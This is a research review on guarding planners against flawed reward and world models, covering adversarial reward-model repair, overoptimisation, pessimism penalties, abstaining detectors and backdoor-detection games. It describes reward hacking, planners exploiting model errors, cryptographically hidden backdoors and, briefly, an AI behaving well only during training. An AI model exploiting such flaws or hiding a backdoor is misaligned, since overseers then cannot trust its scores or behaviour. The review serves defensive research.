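Disagreement can also help developers repair a value model before a planner uses it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a method called Adv-RM that searches for answers that one reward model rates highly and another does not. It works as follows:

1. Take the reward model to be repaired, U₁, and a second reward model, U₂. Put their scores on the same scale.
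2. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers with the highest possible value of U₁ − λU₂, where λ is around 10. Any answer that U₁ rates below the average ordinary answer earns a much lower reward.
3. Keep the answers for which the gap between the models is unusually large.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that U₁ rates above average, and label the ordinary answer as better. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
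5. Repeat the search against the new model.

The search found serious errors in three of the best reward models of the time. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reward model gave a higher score to an answer that people thought was worse. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against one with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. The first gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

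In their own smaller reward models, two rounds of retraining were enough to make the attack fail. Reinforcement learning with a repaired reward model kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as before. Accuracy on a standard test rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, but the whole process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the new examples were too similar to one another.

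Bukharin and colleagues also found a possible reason why disagreement helped Coste and colleagues even though Gleave and Irving had found only weak correlations. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was only −0.05 among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among answers from the adversarial search. Small disagreements between reward models may therefore be mostly noise, while very large ones are a sign of low quality. But the search had looked for large disagreements, so the −0.70 correlation does not show that every bad answer causes one.

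The search can't find errors that both models share, because it rewards answers that U₁ rates highly and U₂ rates low. With λ at 10, an answer that U₁ rates at 2 and U₂ at −2 gets a reward of 2 + 20 = 22. A bad answer that both models rate at 3 gets 3 − 30 = −27, so training steers the language model away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that every reward model wrongly rates highly.

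The attack fails after two rounds, when the search can no longer find answers that U₁ overrates and U₂ does not. A planner that optimises the repaired model is then more likely to end in a misfire that both models overrate, so their agreement does not show that the answer is good. Choosing a very different second model would help, because the search can find errors that U₂ does not share. The two larger reward models seem to have had different errors, since attacks on one did not work on the other.

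Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, look for misfires without a second reward model. They train a language model on human preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write answers people would reject. As it writes, they choose whichever of its likely next words most increases the reward model's score. The finished answer becomes a new training example if it scores higher than one that people preferred. The evidence that the answer is bad comes from people's past choices, so this method could find an error that every reward model shares. However, Pathmanathan and Huang did not have people check the new answers, and the search covers only the kinds of bad answer that a model trained on past rejections is likely to write, so it could miss a harmful treatment unlike any in the hospital's records.

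## Does penalising unfamiliar options work as the search widens?

Retraining a value model fixes only the errors that someone has found. Developers can instead leave the value model unchanged and have the planner subtract a penalty from each option's score, with a larger penalty the less the option resembles past cases. The penalty has to prevent a pattern that researchers have seen in games, chatbots and simulated robots, in which the score keeps rising as the search goes on, while true value rises for a time and then falls.

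### Scores that rise while quality falls

In an early example from Atari video games, Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward rose during training, but its game score, which shows how well it was really playing, plummeted. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reproduce the experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and recommend that people keep giving feedback while an agent trains. People can then correct loopholes as the agent finds them, which they can't do if the reward model is frozen.

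Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the pattern in language models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could check the true value of any answer. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they plotted the gold score against how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. They measured this distance as the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. The gold score rose like the square root of this divergence and then declined.

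For best-of-K, the divergence is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is 5.2 for 512 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. Sampling therefore covers little of the range that training can reach. Training could gradually reach a divergence of 20, but sampling would need the best of about 1.3 billion candidates. If the reward model's errors were harmless normal noise, true value would keep rising with K, roughly like the square root of ln K. The decline in true value therefore indicates that the errors are of a worse kind.

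In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small open language model answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, and used a reward model to pick the best of up to 512 answers to each problem. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 answers.

### Subtracting a penalty

Researchers call the usual remedy pessimism. The planner estimates how uncertain the value model is about each option x, calls this A(x), and picks the option with the highest value of

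U(x) − λ · A(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty λA is at least as large as the value model's error on every option, then

V(chosen) ≥ U(chosen) − λA(chosen) ≥ U(best) − λA(best) ≥ V(best) − 2λA(best)

The first and last steps hold because the penalty is at least as large as the error, and the middle step holds because the planner chose the option with the highest penalised score. The planner therefore loses at most 2λA(best), which is small if the truly best option is familiar. This bound does not depend on the number of candidates, so it would hold for any amount of search.

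The argument works only if the condition holds for every option the search can reach. A single misfire with a high score and a low A breaks its first step, and a wider search is more likely to include one.

### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block call their version of the penalty "caution". It reverses a technique for making learning agents explore, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that a network fails to predict. Caution works like this:

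1. The ordinary language model writes answers to a set of practice questions, which serve as examples of typical answers. They need no labels.
2. The frozen reward model reads each question and answer, and the researchers record its internal features after the first ten layers.
3. A simpler network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those features from the same text.
4. For a new answer, A(x) is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the reward model's actual features. The predictor does well on text like its training examples and tends to do badly on anything else.
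5. The system puts the reward and the penalty on the same scale, combines them, and picks the answer with the best result.

Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied, difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell below gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

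| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy. Yu, Wu and Block say that accuracy there rises steadily with more candidates, but their averages still show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell by two fifths between its peak and 512 candidates, even when the penalty was combined with the reward. The reward model was so misleading on these tasks that a penalty of the chosen strength could not offset its errors.

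Surprisingly, the penalty alone (middle column) beat the combination on two of the three collections, even though it ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer. On GSM8K, adding the reward model's score improved accuracy at 512 candidates by less than a percentage point. All three methods give the same answer when there is only one candidate, so a single answer to a BigBench-Hard question can't have been right much more than 17.3% of the time. Picking typical answers therefore improved accuracy as well as preventing harm.

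Part of the reason is formatting. The instructions asked for the final number after a special marker, and many answers left out the marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long explanation that made an arithmetic error and omitted the marker. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block acknowledge that on easier problems, where most answers contain the right number, the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted ones. It is less clear how the penalty would treat a wrong answer that follows the format and reads like a normal solution.

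The choice of features made a large difference. When the predictor learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. The best predictors had about half the error of the simpler ones but led to lower final accuracy, 78 to 80% instead of 81 to 82%, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, which made those answers harder to detect.

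### What 512 ordinary answers can test

All the candidates came from a language model answering normally. Choosing the best of 512 tests the penalty somewhat, because the winner needs a low penalty as well as a high reward. But nobody searched for text that combined the two, as attackers did with images, so the results are weak evidence about a planner trained to do well on the combined score.

Caution also uses the reward model's early features, so it may miss some of the same failures. But caution worked on ordinary answers because it used those features, so switching to unrelated ones would have a downside.

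Yu, Wu and Block prove that caution beats plain best-of-K in a simplified setting, where answers are normally distributed points and both true value and reward are linear functions of them. The reward model makes errors only along unfamiliar directions. As K grows, the true value of the answer chosen with caution approaches 100% of the best available answer's. Plain best-of-K levels off at a lower fraction, about 71% if the errors vary as much as true value does.

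This setting leaves out both hard parts of the problem. Plain best-of-K keeps improving here as K grows, so the penalty has no decline to prevent. The reward model is also assumed to make no errors along familiar directions, so a misfire that looks familiar cannot occur. The hospital's drug that steadies every reading while the heart fails would violate that assumption.

### Capping how far the search can favour an answer

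In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) limit how much more likely the search can make any answer than it was under the original language model, which they call the base model. This does not require anyone to recognise a misfire.

Their argument starts from ε, the reward model's root mean squared error on answers that the base model writes. Choosing the best of K answers can make an answer at most K times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on chosen answers is at most Kε², and the average overrating is at most ε√K. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, this limit is 0.1 with four candidates. With 400 it is 1, which any overrating on this scale would satisfy.

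This limit grows much faster than the √(2 ln K) for normal errors because it allows for any pattern of errors, including rare and enormous ones. Suppose the reward model is perfect except for one kind of answer, which the base model writes once in 400 times and which scores 1 instead of 0. Then ε is 0.05. A sample of four answers includes one of this kind about 1% of the time, and a sample of 400 does about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any K, losses as large as this limit occur in some cases, up to logarithmic factors.

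Their method draws many answers from the base model but does not simply take the top one. It selects an answer x with a probability proportional to its original probability times

max(0, (U(x) − t)/β)

where β controls how cautious the method is, and the threshold t makes these weights average 1 over the base model's answers. If scores run from 0 to R, no weight can exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer can become at most 11 times as likely, however many candidates the system draws. The misfire that occurs once in 400 answers would therefore win less than 3% of the time, even in a search over a million.

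The more common penalty on KL divergence limits increases in an answer's probability much more weakly. It allows the probability to grow by a factor of up to e^(R/β), which is about 22,000 for the same R and β.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, the loss is at most a constant times ε√C. C measures how much more likely the base model's good answers would have to become. If one in ten of the base model's answers is correct and the goal is to answer correctly every time, C is 10. They also prove that no method can guarantee better than this, apart from the constant, if it knows only the reward model's average error. Once the number of candidates, K, is large enough, the guarantee no longer depends on it. The guarantee only sets a minimum, so performance can still fall as K grows if it starts above that minimum.

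The guarantee has three drawbacks. The right β depends on ε and C, which the designers may not know. The method needs somewhat more candidates to reach its optimum than best-of-K needs to reach its own, which is weaker. The guarantee is also useful only for improvements that the base model already makes fairly often. If an excellent treatment plan appeared once in 10,000 ordinary plans, C would be 10,000, and with ε at 0.05 the limit on the loss would be several times the whole scale.

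In tests with 8,192 candidates from a small language model, plain best-of-K with the weakest of four reward models left accuracy on GSM8K 5.6% below that of a single answer. The capped method avoided this loss and finished 0.9% above. The cap made little difference with the strongest reward model, where plain best-of-K gained 13.1% and the capped method 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the noise, and Huang and colleagues used the best β they found for each comparison.

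Yu, Wu and Block consider the cap too conservative, because it holds back every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Caution can let a good unusual answer through, but it has to distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones. The capped method does not need to make that distinction, and it does not rely on a familiarity signal that a search could exploit.

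### Plans made inside a learned model

A reward model scores a chatbot's answer after it is finished, but a treatment plan unfolds over hours or days, so the planner must predict what each step will do. Many robot planners use a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the one after it, and searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted final state.

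Even with a perfect value model, the search can favour plans whose results the world model mispredicts. Pham and Bera (2026) point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that such errors can determine which plan the search picks even when they are rare in the training data.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) applied pessimism to this problem in *MOPO*. They wanted a system to learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything out, as a hospital would. They first show that the gap between a plan's predicted and real totals is the sum, over its steps, of how much the world model overestimates the value of what comes next.

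Small errors can therefore do great damage. Suppose every step is worth 1 and the planner discounts each later step by a further 1%, so that a flawless plan is worth 100. If the world model omits a 1% chance, at every step, of an irreversible collapse after which every step is worth 0, the planner will value the plan at 100 when it is worth about 50. The model's next-step predictions would still be right 99% of the time when tested.

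MOPO subtracts λu from the reward at each step, where u is an estimate of the world model's error for that state and action. If u is never too low for any state and action, the penalised total reward never exceeds the real one, so a plan that looks good after the penalty is good. In practice, Tianhe Yu and colleagues estimate u from the learned model's own predicted variance, a rule of thumb that the proof does not cover. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the same penalty to training controllers for real robots.

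### Drifting far in familiar steps

A plan can also pass a test at every step and still reach an unusual state. Suppose the records show doctors adjusting a drug's dose every hour, with changes that average zero and have a standard deviation of one unit. About 16% of the changes are increases of a unit or more, so a plan that raises the dose by one unit looks ordinary in any given hour. After 20 hours of this, the dose is 20 units higher, whereas 20 independent changes of the usual size would typically move it by only about 4.5 units.

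A detector that measured the total dose would easily catch this plan. But the designers would have to think of checking the total, and a sequence can be unusual in many other ways, such as its order or timing.

The drift is harder to catch in the patient's condition than in the plan. Suppose the world model's hourly predictions of heart function have errors with a standard deviation of one unit. Over 20 hours, independent errors would again add up to about 4.5 units. But a planner that favours optimistic predictions may find a plan for which the model overestimates heart function by one unit every hour, so the patient ends up 20 units worse than predicted. No single error is unusual, and the detector checks only the predicted states, which may look healthy throughout.

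MOPO's penalty has some advantage here over a pass-or-fail test because it adds up across steps. Twenty slightly uncertain steps incur twenty times the penalty of one. But the total is still close to zero if the model's estimated uncertainty is near zero at every step.

### What happens when a planner searches for longer

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether longer searches in released world models produce worse plans. Their main planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator to see its true result.

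In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted outcome kept getting better. By round 30, it failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The success rate fell less in two other tasks, from 68% to 64% in one where a robot arm moves a cube and from 80% to 77% in another with two rooms. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven later failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six on at most 8%.

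Familiarity could not identify the failed plans. Tian and colleagues measured how far each plan's predicted end was from the nearest training example. This distance separated failed plans from successful ones with a score of 0.47 for Wall and 0.46 for the cube task, where 0.5 is guessing. Other scores based on the predictions reached at most 0.63. In all but one of the failures on Wall, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The planner had searched for plans whose predicted future looked like success, so the predictions for good and bad plans both looked successful.

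Plans in the cube task also drifted through ordinary steps. Only 3% of the actions were outside the training data's range, and forcing every action into that range left the share of lost problems at 16%. The failing plans combined normal actions into a sequence that the world model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall after 30 rounds. Penalties worked better than detectors. A penalty only has to push the search away from bad plans on average, without classifying each one correctly.

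| Remedy | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the data | 52% |
| Penalise disagreement among five world models | 61% |
| Penalise a mismatch between actions and predictions | 76% |
| Correct the training data and retrain | 82% |

The mismatch penalty, or round-trip check, uses information that a familiarity score ignores. A small network learns from real recordings to estimate, from two successive states, the total movement commanded by the actions between them. During planning, the network does the same with predicted states. If the world model predicts a short move after actions that command a long one, the network's estimate differs from the commanded total, and the planner penalises the plan.

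In the Wall data, the agent in the images moved two units for each unit of action, but its recorded position changed by only one. The world model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the inconsistency with oversized actions. The model's error on ordinary validation data had not revealed the problem.

The round-trip check did not always stop further search from making the planner worse. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, still far above the 28% without it. Neither tripling the number of candidates per round nor doubling the rounds on the cube task did any harm. The planner minimises the mismatch as part of its objective, so a longer search has more chances to find bad plans whose predictions match their actions.

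The check also lowered success where the planner was already reliable. With one world model, success at pushing a block fell from 67% to 52%, and in a maze that the planner had always solved, success fell to 92%. Tian and colleagues advise against using the check with such planners. To find out which planners need the penalty, they run the plans in a simulator. This is easy for a robot, but no equivalent test exists for an untried treatment.

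Replanning can help even without the check, but only if the first plan has not done permanent harm. On Wall, an agent that could carry out a plan, see where it had ended up and make a second one solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. Each search in that test also stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans had started to deteriorate. On the cube task, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

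### Following the slope

Gradient-based planners search more aggressively than sampling planners. They use the world model's internal workings to calculate which change to each action would most improve the predicted outcome. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied these planners in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. In a maze task, the predicted outcome improved steadily while the real one did not. A sampling planner in the same maze showed almost no gap between the two, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' result for that maze but not with their results for Wall.

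The obvious repair is to keep supplying feedback on what the planner actually does, as Leike and colleagues suggested for reward models. Agrawal and colleagues ran the planner's plans in a simulator, added the true results to the training data and retrained the world model. They also tried adversarial training, in which they slightly altered recorded actions and states in whatever direction most increased the model's prediction error, then trained on the altered versions. The table shows how often the slope-following planner then succeeded with replanning.

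| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's own plans | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |

Training the model on the states the planner had reached helped in only one task. Agrawal and colleagues think the main problem was that predicted outcomes varied unevenly with the actions, creating many small false optima where the planner could get stuck. Adversarial training smoothed this relationship, but adding more data of the same kind did not. Adversarial training also needs no simulator, so in principle a hospital could use it with existing records. However, it covers only small changes to recorded cases, and making the changes too large worsened planning.

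## Can any detector be guaranteed to work against strong search?

The detectors and penalties in the experiments so far all missed some failures, so a longer or better-aimed search might find one. The strict abstention rule gives a verdict only where all the hypotheses that fit the evidence agree, so it misses no failures if the true hypothesis is among those considered.

### A detector that leaves nothing to find

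Suppose the hospital knows that 2 mg and 5 mg of a drug are safe, that 1 mg is unsafe because it leaves the disease untreated, and that 9 mg is unsafe because it is toxic. It also assumes that the safe doses form a single interval. Under the strict rule, its detector checks every interval that fits these four facts:

- From 2 to 5 mg the verdict is "safe", because any interval that contains 2 and 5 contains everything between them.
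- Below 1 mg and above 9 mg it is "unsafe", because an interval could reach those doses only by including 1 or 9.
- Between 1 and 2 mg, and between 5 and 9 mg, some of the intervals include the dose and others don't, so the detector abstains.

If the value model scores larger doses higher, the planner will choose 5 mg whether it compares ten doses or ten billion. The true set of safe doses is one of the intervals, so they can't all be wrong about the same dose. This holds however the planner picks its doses, and whether or not it has information about how the detector works.

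Now suppose the assumption is wrong, and 3.5 mg is unsafe even though 2 mg and 5 mg are safe. Every interval that contains 2 and 5 also contains 3.5, so all the hypotheses wrongly classify 3.5 mg as safe. Because they agree, the detector does not flag it. If the value model scores 3.5 mg highest, the planner will choose it. A better calculation from the same hypotheses would not help, just as no calculation on an ensemble's scores can reveal an error that all its members share.

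The hospital could protect itself by assuming less. If it allows the safe doses to form up to two intervals, the detector no longer accepts 3.5 mg, because one interval might end at 2 and the other begin at 5. But the detector also abstains on every other untested dose, leaving verdicts only for the four already tested. Even 20 mg might lie in a small safe interval of its own. If the hospital tested 3.5 mg and found it unsafe, the two intervals would have to lie on either side of 3.5, so the detector could again reject doses below 1 or above 9. The weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but it requires more tests or leads to more abstentions.

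### Accepting a few errors

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that the strict rule can abstain on every new input, even when the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 different doses, all safe, and assumes that any unsafe doses form one interval. That interval could fit between any two neighbouring doses in the records, so any untested dose might be unsafe and the strict rule accepts none of them.

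Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that a detector can have a guarantee if it examines the new inputs as a group before deciding which to accept. It does not need the right answers for them. Suppose the planner in the example proposes 1,000 doses. The detector abstains on any gap between neighbouring recorded doses that contains more than ten proposals, and accepts all other proposals. The unsafe interval lies inside a single gap, and the detector accepts proposals from that gap only if there are at most ten, so it accepts at most ten unsafe doses. If the proposals are ordinary doses from the same source as the records, few gaps will contain more than ten, and the detector will abstain on only about six of the 1,000.

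The detector needs to see the proposals before it fixes its rule, because an adversary that finds one error can repeat it. If the rule is fixed in advance, it must either accept or reject each gap in the detector's data, and the adversary can put every proposal in a gap that the rule wrongly accepts. Examining the proposals first will reveal that they are clustered there.

The general method, called Rejectron, works for any class of yes-or-no rules:

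1. Train a classifier h on the labelled records.
2. Collect the unlabelled new inputs.
3. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every record but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
4. Abstain wherever h and c disagree, and repeat the search on the inputs that remain. Stop when no such c exists.

When the method stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the new inputs. If they made up more, the true rule would be a suitable c, because it agrees with h on every record and disagrees with it on those inputs, and the method would have continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Since there are few rounds and none rejects a record, the method is also unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source as the records.

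How unlikely depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For intervals it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three doses without the middle one. With n records and n new inputs, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects is, with high probability, at most about

(2d/ε) · log₂(2n) / n

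With d = 2, a million records and ε = 1%, this is 0.84%. With d = 1,000, it is more than 100%, so the same million records give no guarantee about rejections. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 1,000.

The guarantee holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power that knows the records, the classifier and the true rule. Unlike Tramèr's reduction, it also covers inputs that are nothing like the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of the method on handwritten letters. Their adversary took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image. A leading abstention method that fixed its rule in advance got the adversarial images wrong. A classifier that learned to tell the training images from the new ones could reject most of the copies while rejecting few ordinary letters.

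### From a batch of inputs to a single choice

Goldwasser and colleagues limit the share of new inputs that the detector wrongly accepts to ε. If a planner proposes a million candidate plans and ε is 1%, the guarantee allows 10,000 misses. The planner carries out only one plan, and if the misses outscore the good plans, it will carry out a miss. Setting ε below one in a million would rule out every miss, but Rejectron would then become the strict rule, applied to the million proposals. The limit on the share of ordinary inputs it rejects would also rise above 100%, so it could reject all of them without breaking the guarantee.

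The hospital would do better to apply the method to the winning plans. Suppose it collects the winners for 1,000 patients and runs the detector on that batch with ε at 1%. The detector then accepts bad plans for at most ten of those patients, however hard the planner searched. If the planner replaces the rejected plans, the hospital has to run the detector again on the whole new batch, and the same limit applies. But nothing limits how many unusual plans the detector rejects. If a planner always proposes novel treatments, the detector may reject them all, leaving the hospital safer but with no new treatments.

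Kalai and Kanade put a price on this. They charge 1 for an error and a smaller amount α for an abstention, then choose where to abstain so that the worst possible total over all the rules that fit the records is as low as possible. The average cost per input is at most

α · T + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

where T runs from 0, if the new inputs are distributed like the records, to 1, if the two do not overlap at all. The detector does almost as well as if someone had told it where the records ran out. For a planner whose proposals all lie outside the records, though, T is 1 and the limit is slightly above α. Abstaining every time would also cost α.

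Several assumptions behind these results fit a value concept poorly. The results assume that the true rule belongs to the class and is the same for records and new inputs. When a concept splinters, a good plan and a bad one can have the same recorded features, so no rule based only on those features can classify both correctly.

The labels must also be nearly error-free. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule in the class is wrong about 2% of the records and 2% of the new inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and ordinary rejections both stay below 5%. Clinicians' judgements of who is doing well surely contain more errors than that. The problem is worse when a chart misleads every clinician, because the method then treats their shared mistake as part of the true rule.

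Rejectron can also take too long to run, because it repeatedly has to find the best-fitting rule in a class, which can be intractable even for simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient methods for several standard classes by assuming that the training data follow a known, simple distribution, such as the normal. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) added more classes. Its method looks for a formula whose average is much larger over the new inputs than over the training data, then removes the inputs responsible. For rules that compare a quadratic formula with a threshold, this cuts the running time from exponential in the number of measurements to polynomial, provided that each measurement in the training data is an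 independent coin flip, which is far from true of hospital records.

Other work changed what the detector has to do. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a method that can only accept or reject a whole batch is enough to build one that abstains on individual inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, where an adversary inserts some of its own among the ordinary ones. This setting is closer to a hospital's, because a hospital can't wait for 1,000 patients to arrive before treating the first.

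### Stopping partway through a plan

In a plan with many steps, an early mistake changes what comes later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case. The system learns to imitate an expert using records of what the expert saw and did in a familiar setting, and records of only what the expert saw in a new setting. For example, the familiar hospital might record patients' vital signs and every dose, while the new one records only vital signs.

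The system picks a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits all the familiar records, and a small set of alternative policies, called validators, that also fit them. It follows its chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stops.

Goel, Pei and Wang show that a small set of validators is enough, even when the pool of policies that fit the records is very large. Suppose we draw 100 policies at random from that pool. By symmetry, the chance that the last one drawn departs from the chosen policy strictly before any of the other 99 is at most 1%. If the expert's policy were such a draw, 99 validators would therefore stop the system in time on at least 99% of runs. The expert's policy is not a random draw, but a standard theorem about two-player games gives a way to choose validators that works just as well, on average, against any fixed policy in the pool.

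This avoids the data requirements of checking every step separately, which grow with the square of the number of steps. Checked that way, a plan with 20 hourly steps would need 400 times as much data as a plan with one. The validators need no extra data for longer plans if one policy covers all the steps and the total possible harm stays the same. When policies choose actions partly at random, two of them may differ a little at every step without any single difference being alarming, so the system adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a limit.

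Goel, Pei and Wang tried a simplified version on a simulated spacecraft trained to land in still air. With only three validators and a suitable limit, it almost never handed control back to the expert in still air but often did in wind. They chose the validators by a rule of thumb that the proofs do not cover.

Stopping helps only if the situation is still recoverable. The basic guarantee counts only the harm done before the system stops, so it can hold even if a patient is past saving when the doctor takes over. Goel, Pei and Wang also prove a guarantee that counts harm over the whole episode, including after the handover.

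The method limits errors in imitation, but a planner is supposed to do more than imitate. The method needs records from the new setting that show where the *expert* goes, and there are none if a search leads to treatments no doctor has tried. The expert's policy also has to be in the pool, or close to it. If the best policy in the pool differs from the expert's on a share Δ of runs, the guaranteed limits on stopping and on extra harm include a term of order √Δ, so a mismatch on 1% of runs can contribute roughly 10%.

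### Detecting a planted exception

Suppose instead that a value model is right almost everywhere, and the detector's job is to recognise the rare plan on which it is wrong. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. The game has four steps:

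1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original yes-or-no function f from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and may differ on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. It can examine the function in full, and has to tell which case it is in.

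With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is again the VC dimension. The more examples it takes to learn a function in the class, the rarer the alteration has to be.

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function. Suppose d is 100 and the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and labels them with the function it received. The chance that the two functions agree on all of these inputs is about 82%. The defender then uses the sample to predict the answer for the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions differ from the function's output. If the functions could differ on one input in 100, a sample could contain only about 20 inputs to have the same chance of avoiding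 the differences, which is too few to learn from.

These results depend on the trigger being picked at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Christiano and colleagues show why with one of the simplest classes of functions, in which each function marks exactly one input and the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the attacker learns the trigger before choosing either function. It picks an original that marks the trigger and an altered function that marks some other input at random. Whether the defender receives the original or the altered function, it sees a function that marks one random input, along with another random input that is almost certainly unmarked. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it can only guess. The same thing happens if the attacker chooses the original first and then picks the input it marks as the trigger.

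A planner is closer to the attacker who picks the trigger, because it searches for the plan that reaches the detector rather than drawing it at random. The positive result therefore does not apply to that plan.

Relearning can also miss errors that fit what the function does elsewhere, because it catches only the odd exceptions. If the hospital's value model overrates a drug because it has learned that steady readings mean health, a model that relearns from its scores will learn this too and overrate the same drug. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about an AI that learned in training to behave well only while it was in training. They find it unsatisfying to rely on learning to expose this problem, because the same kind of learning produced it.

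### When the defender has limited time

The relearning strategy can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a faster one exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable. For general circuits, which can represent any efficient computation, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This holds even when the trigger is chosen at random and the altered function differs from the original only on that input.

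The attacker's original circuit uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The attacker makes the altered circuit by removing from the key only the information needed to compute the answer on the trigger, then hard-coding the wrong answer there. It then scrambles both circuits with a cryptographic technique that hides how they work but preserves what they compute. An efficient defender cannot distinguish the correct answer on the trigger from a coin flip, so it cannot tell that the altered circuit's answer is wrong.

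As Christiano and colleagues say, ordinary training is unlikely to produce a construction like this, though it may produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. They also note that anyone with the original key could find the trigger easily. The developers of a value model have its training data and training history, which may similarly give them more useful information than the defender has in the game.

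Some detectors also avoid relearning by examining how a function reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues give one for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and answer at the end of a branch. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, each tree has at most 1,000 branches, and the original and altered trees differ on at most one input in a trillion. If the original tree asks *a* questions about the trigger and the altered tree asks *b*, then at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*) follows the same branches as the trigger in both trees, and the trees differ on all of those inputs. So *a* + *b* must be at least 40.

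A random input has at most a one-in-a-million chance of following any given branch for 20 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, its chance of going through 20 questions is below 0.1%. The trigger therefore almost certainly goes through fewer than 20 questions in the original tree, but it must go through more than 20 in the altered one, so the defender can tell which tree it has by counting them.

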